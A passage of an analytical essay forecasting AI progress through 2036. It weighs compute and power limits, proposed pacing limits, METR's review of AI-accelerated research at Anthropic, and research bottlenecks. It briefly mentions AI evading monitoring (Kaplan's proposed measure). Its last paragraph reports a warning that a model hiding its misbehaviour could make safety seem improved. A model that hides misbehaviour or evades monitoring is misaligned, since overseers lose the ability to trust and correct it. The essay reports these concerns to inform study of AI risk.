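The most detailed estimates of these limits come from *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI worked out how large a training run each input could support in 2030. The last column shows when the run described above would reach that size.

| Input | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run, in operations | When fourfold growth gets there |
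|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, from several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Early 2028 to mid-2031 |
| AI chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Spring 2029 to early 2032 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | End of 2028 to late 2034 |

The dates are approximate because they are calculated as if supply were fixed at its 2030 level, but it will be lower before then and higher afterwards. The range for data is the widest, mainly because nobody knows how much a model can learn from video, repeated text or text written by other models.

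The largest data centers are already growing more slowly than fourfold a year. Epoch AI puts the largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be growth of a little over twofold a year. Developers can train one model across several sites, but each site needs its own land, power and permits, and one that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

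Permits for data centers may become harder to get. In November 2026, communities in 10 US states voted on 41 measures that would restrict data centers, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Companies can build elsewhere, so these votes are more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

Chip sales are still growing fast. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If a dollar also bought 49% more computing power than a year earlier, Nvidia sold about three times as much computing power.

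### Who pays

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. So far its revenue has more than covered this spending. In September, revenue was running at about $65 billion a year and compute spending at close to $40 billion.

The industry as a whole depends much more on future customers. Epoch AI notes that investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, about ten times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July. Other companies also earn money from these data centers, but investors are counting on revenue that doesn't exist yet. If that revenue comes late, investment could fall well before electricity runs short.

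Leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than the industry because they use only part of the world's AI compute and can take a larger share each year. If a laboratory buys 5% of all new capacity, quadruples its spending every year, and gets more compute per dollar as chips improve, its purchases would grow about sixfold a year while total new capacity grows 2.5-fold. It would need all the new capacity in the world in about three and a half years. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to reach a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as total production.

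Even total production of computing power can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years. Although each dollar will buy more computing power over time, spending would still have to rise by about 68% a year, from $1 trillion to $10 trillion by mid-2031 and $177 trillion by the end of 2036. Growth in training compute will therefore probably slow sharply between about 2028 and 2032. It could continue for longer if AI itself made the economy grow much faster.

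### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues modelled this case in November 2025. In their model, the length of task an AI system can finish, called its time horizon, depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. A shortage of compute therefore slows progress by limiting both training runs and the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In the long run, time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so if compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

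To test the first part, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms, so their differences come mostly from compute. Ten times as much compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was fairly steady but weakened slightly for the largest models, which may indicate diminishing returns.

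Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI can do one-month software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than it would without the slowdown. More ambitious milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows. Delays are also longer if returns diminish, in which case AI would reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

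Some of these dates are already outdated. METR's 27-hour horizon in November 2026 is two-thirds of a working week, and at the recent rate it would reach a full week in about two months. The link between compute and horizons is more useful than the dates. Suppose horizons double every seven months until the end of 2029 while compute quadruples every year, and then spending stops growing. Compute would then grow only 1.49-fold a year, as chips provide more computing power per dollar, and horizons would double about every 24 months.

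Even so, the 50% horizon would reach about 10,000 hours, or five working years, by December 2036. If the gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons stay as they are in recent models, the 80% horizon would be between four and a half months and a year. That would be long enough for the middle version of the forecast, but only for software tasks that a computer can check. If spending instead stopped growing at the end of 2026, the 50% horizon would reach only about five months by 2036.

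### Whether better algorithms can make up the difference

People usually reply that researchers will find ways to do more with the compute they have. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year after compute slowed, effective compute would still grow about fivefold a year. Horizons would then double every 11 months instead of every 24, and the 50% horizon in 2036 would be about 170,000 hours instead of 10,000. The disagreement is therefore about how much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute.

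Recent progress gives some support to the optimists. Epoch AI links the faster gains of reasoning models to reinforcement learning and longer computation before answering. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's progress sped up. But compute was growing quickly throughout, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

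New training methods can also give a one-time boost. If a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount fiftyfold while raising its total training compute by only about half. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the total, another fiftyfold increase would require about 25 times as much training compute overall.

Text prediction also improved suddenly in 2026. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast.

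This may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, using compute it already had. gw does not claim to know this, but it fits the timing, and a company can clear such a backlog only once.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where earlier gains in training efficiency came from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models with different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it 44 times as efficient, which is a factor of about 1.9 a year.

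According to Patel and Han, work on model design still mattered, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models grow, calculations can become unstable, for example, or chips can run out of memory. Much of the benefit of better design would disappear if compute stopped growing. Gains from better data are limited too, because companies can filter a fixed collection of text only so well. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI can replace new human text. Their largest runs were also hundreds of millions of times smaller than the run assumed above, so the relative benefits of better data and better model design may be different at the frontier.

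In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) notes that extra labor from AI sped up research at Anthropic without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back, but that a shortage could still do so later. Some algorithms may also work only at scales nobody has tried yet, in which case finding them would require larger runs.

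Better algorithms will probably offset only part of a slowdown. A doubling time between 11 and 24 months is a reasonable guess for the years after growth in compute slows, unless AI speeds up research much more than it has so far.

### Deliberate limits

Companies may also choose to slow down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI's behavior well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea and called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not say where the first limit should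 be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his three reasons:

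- **Loss misses reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Companies could cheat.** Changes to training can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker.
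- **It would change what companies do.** They would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended.

Kaplan would also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Another problem is that the companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the perplexity. If two models predicted a page equally well, but one divided it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, the second model's loss per token would be a third lower. Measuring the loss per character on the same text would solve this.

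Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for laws that include a limit on how quickly companies use AI to improve AI. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

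These waits would have only a modest effect on what AI can do by 2036. If each new generation of models takes six months and the whole wait is lost time, a 14-day wait per generation would reduce the next ten years of progress to 9.3 years' worth, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to about seven. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a much longer slowdown. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years and probably require an agreement with China, because the US lead is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate. Such a slowdown could keep even the middle version of the forecast from coming true by 2036, regardless of the supply of chips and electricity.

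## Whether AI research done by AI will speed up progress

If AI can do much of the research that improves AI, developers could make faster progress even while computing power grows more slowly. Better models would help build still better ones. The AI Futures Project's dates in 2027 depend heavily on this feedback loop.

### Three stages of the loop

Davidson divides the loop into three stages:

1. Better models supply more research labor.
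2. More labor adds to the total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments.
3. More effort produces better models.

The loop can weaken at any of these stages. Models may write code quickly but be poor at choosing experiments, in which case they add little useful labor. Extra labor may achieve little if there are too few chips to run more experiments. It may also bring smaller gains if researchers have already found the easiest improvements.

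Suppose a company needs 12 months to improve its models by a certain amount, and each such improvement makes the next one twice as hard. If each improvement also triples the company's research effort, the next two take 8 months and then a little over 5, so progress speeds up. If each improvement raises effort only 1.5-fold, the next two take 16 months and then about 21, so progress slows down even though AI is contributing more than before.

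Davidson therefore separates the prediction that AI will soon automate AI research from the prediction that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He thinks METR's study of Anthropic is strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

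### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

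METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

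Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's scores understate its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the speedup, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which agrees with the 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone that Lifland and colleagues inferred.

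Outsiders can't check most of the case for these conclusions. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence was also ambiguous, so publishing it might not settle the question.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

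METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the key parts of training without human help, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

### Other explanations for the speedup

Part of the apparent speedup could be a one-time jump. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the faster progress may be temporary if it came from an unusually large model, because later models would return to the usual growth in computing power.

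A one-time jump probably can't explain all of the recent rise in scores on METR's graph. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos and found that scores afterwards still rose 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz argues that a jump with no lasting speedup could fit the scores of the public models alone, but not those of Anthropic's unreleased models. However, dprkay warns that the scores are so uncertain that the pattern could be noise.

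Another possibility is that Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and each company has sped up once.

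This fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. METR thinks AI explains why the faster pace has continued, but its reasons are redacted. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so if agents are now speeding up research as much as METR believes, OpenAI's models should show a second speedup.

Running more experiments may also have contributed to Anthropic's speedup. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but companies also need compute to test ideas before they train a new model. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli's formula gives labor a weight of 55% and compute for experiments 45%, so if both grew by the same factor, labor would account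 for 55% of their combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves about 44% of the speedup for AI labor, consistent with Tadepalli's estimate of less than half.

The public evidence supports a 1.5x speedup about as well as a 2x speedup. METR's higher figure depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### How much extra labor a doubling requires

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how large that speedup would have to be.

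If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold. Doubling that growth rate means fitting two years of growth into one, so effective compute would grow 196-fold (14 × 14) in a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 49-fold, which is about 3.1 years of progress at the original rate.

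More generally, if compute grows r times as fast as efficiency, algorithmic progress has to become 2 + r times as fast. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 1. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step is to work out how much labor would produce that speedup. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics:

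speed of algorithmic progress = L^a × X^(1−a)

Here L is research labor, X is compute for experiments, and a is the weight of labor. Both L and X start at 1. If labor and compute count equally (a = 0.5), making progress s times as fast with the same compute takes s² times as much labor, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much. The amount of labor needed depends strongly on a.

| Weight of labor | Labor needed for 2x algorithmic progress | For 2.5x | For 3x |
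|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10x | 21x | 39x |
| 50% (Cotra) | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| 55% (Tadepalli) | 3.5x | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 70% | 2.7x | 3.7x | 4.8x |

The estimate also depends on the speedup METR measured. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the same method with equal weights would imply 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labor, even if AI caused the entire speedup.

Cotra raises the estimate for the present to perhaps tenfold, because several months of faster progress have used up some of the easier ideas. Tenfold means that every researcher does everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work.

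Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speedup, which seems to support Cotra's figure, but only weakly. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In METR's first trial with software developers, people thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Counting output has problems too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

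METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more direct measurement from a small experiment. Researchers had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This supports the first stage of Davidson's loop, since a better model supplied more useful labor. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and a script's running time is unusually easy to measure.

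### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Until June, the agents that OpenAI's researchers used ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though OpenAI had more compute than the year before.

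These figures measure how much the agents work, not how much they achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI itself cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as such measures. People still set its research priorities and chose which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

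The work that agents can't do limits how much they can speed up a project. Suppose agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the usual speed. A project that used to take 100 days would take 28, which is 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 20 days. To reach Cotra's tenfold speedup, agents would have to speed up more than 90% of the work.

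Choosing what to study may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks test software engineering and provide little evidence of how well AI generates and ranks research ideas. But it cites a 2025 study in which AI predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. AI may therefore be able to help with some choices about what to study before it can direct a whole research program.

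### Whether experiments will hold research back

Cotra's formula assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for a lack of compute. People who expect a severe bottleneck think the two are more like flour and eggs in a recipe, where more of one soon stops helping. A simple formula for this is

speed of algorithmic progress = 2 / (1/L + 1/X)

With compute for experiments held constant, three times as much labor makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and nine times as much makes it 1.8 times as fast. No amount of labor can make it more than twice as fast.

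If Anthropic has doubled its overall pace through extra labor alone, this formula must be wrong, because algorithmic progress would have had to speed up by more than a factor of two. Davidson makes this argument against the strongest bottleneck theories. Tadepalli objects that compute for experiments may also have grown faster, which weakens the argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, which would help settle the question.

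Better researchers can also learn more with the same chips. They can test an idea on a smaller model, stop a failing experiment early, or use one experiment to answer several questions. These savings have limits, especially if some algorithms work only in very large models.

The bottleneck will matter more when compute growth slows, probably between 2028 and 2032. If training compute then grew only 1.49-fold a year, algorithmic progress would have to be about 1.8 times as fast as before to keep effective compute growing 14-fold a year. Cotra's calculation suggests that Anthropic has already exceeded that speedup. But extra labor would achieve less if compute for experiments were also scarce, so the present speedup may not be enough to offset the slower growth in compute.

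### Whether ideas will become too hard to find

Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more compute. If AI speeds up progress, the easy ideas run out sooner, while the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate. As Cotra points out, AI's contribution then has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

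The main reply is that AI labor can grow much faster than a human workforce. A company can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it has trained one, and each new model may be a better researcher. If AI labor grows faster than research gets harder, progress will keep accelerating. Cotra calculates that simply extending such a trend would lead to superintelligence within a year.

The trend may break well before then. dprkay estimates that OpenAI's heaviest users doubled their spending on AI in about five weeks last summer, to roughly $7,500 a day each. At that rate, each would be spending more than $7 million a day after a year. Cheaper models would help, but companies would still run out of money or chips long before AI labor had grown a thousandfold.

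There is limited evidence about how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Davidson thinks recent research has produced slightly more progress than expected for the effort, partly because reinforcement learning opened up easier gains. Companies may not find another such method when the gains from existing ones run out.

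### Robots and slow feedback

Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, its other abilities may improve more slowly. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and a company can test a new training method on such tasks entirely in its data center. Robot developers also have to build hardware, record movements and test their machines in real homes.

Suppose researchers spend three months designing algorithms for a new generation of household robots and nine months collecting data and testing. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the cycle would take 9.3 months instead of 12, so robots would improve only about 1.3 times as fast. The same applies to other work with slow feedback, such as clinical trials of new drugs.

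AI research could shorten these delays indirectly. A better learning algorithm might need fewer demonstrations, and a better simulator could replace some tests in homes. GPT-6 Astra's unexpected skill at controlling robots suggests that general progress can carry over to physical tasks. But it was much better at deciding what to do than at handling objects precisely, so general progress may help less with precise handling.

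Some research goals are also harder to measure than others. Chan and colleagues warn that automation may speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on its safety, because a model that hides its misbehavior can make safety seem to improve when it hasn't. Judgment in office work is similarly hard to measure. An AI researcher can quickly test whether a new model writes faster code, but may have to wait years to learn whether it gives better advice on where to build a factory.
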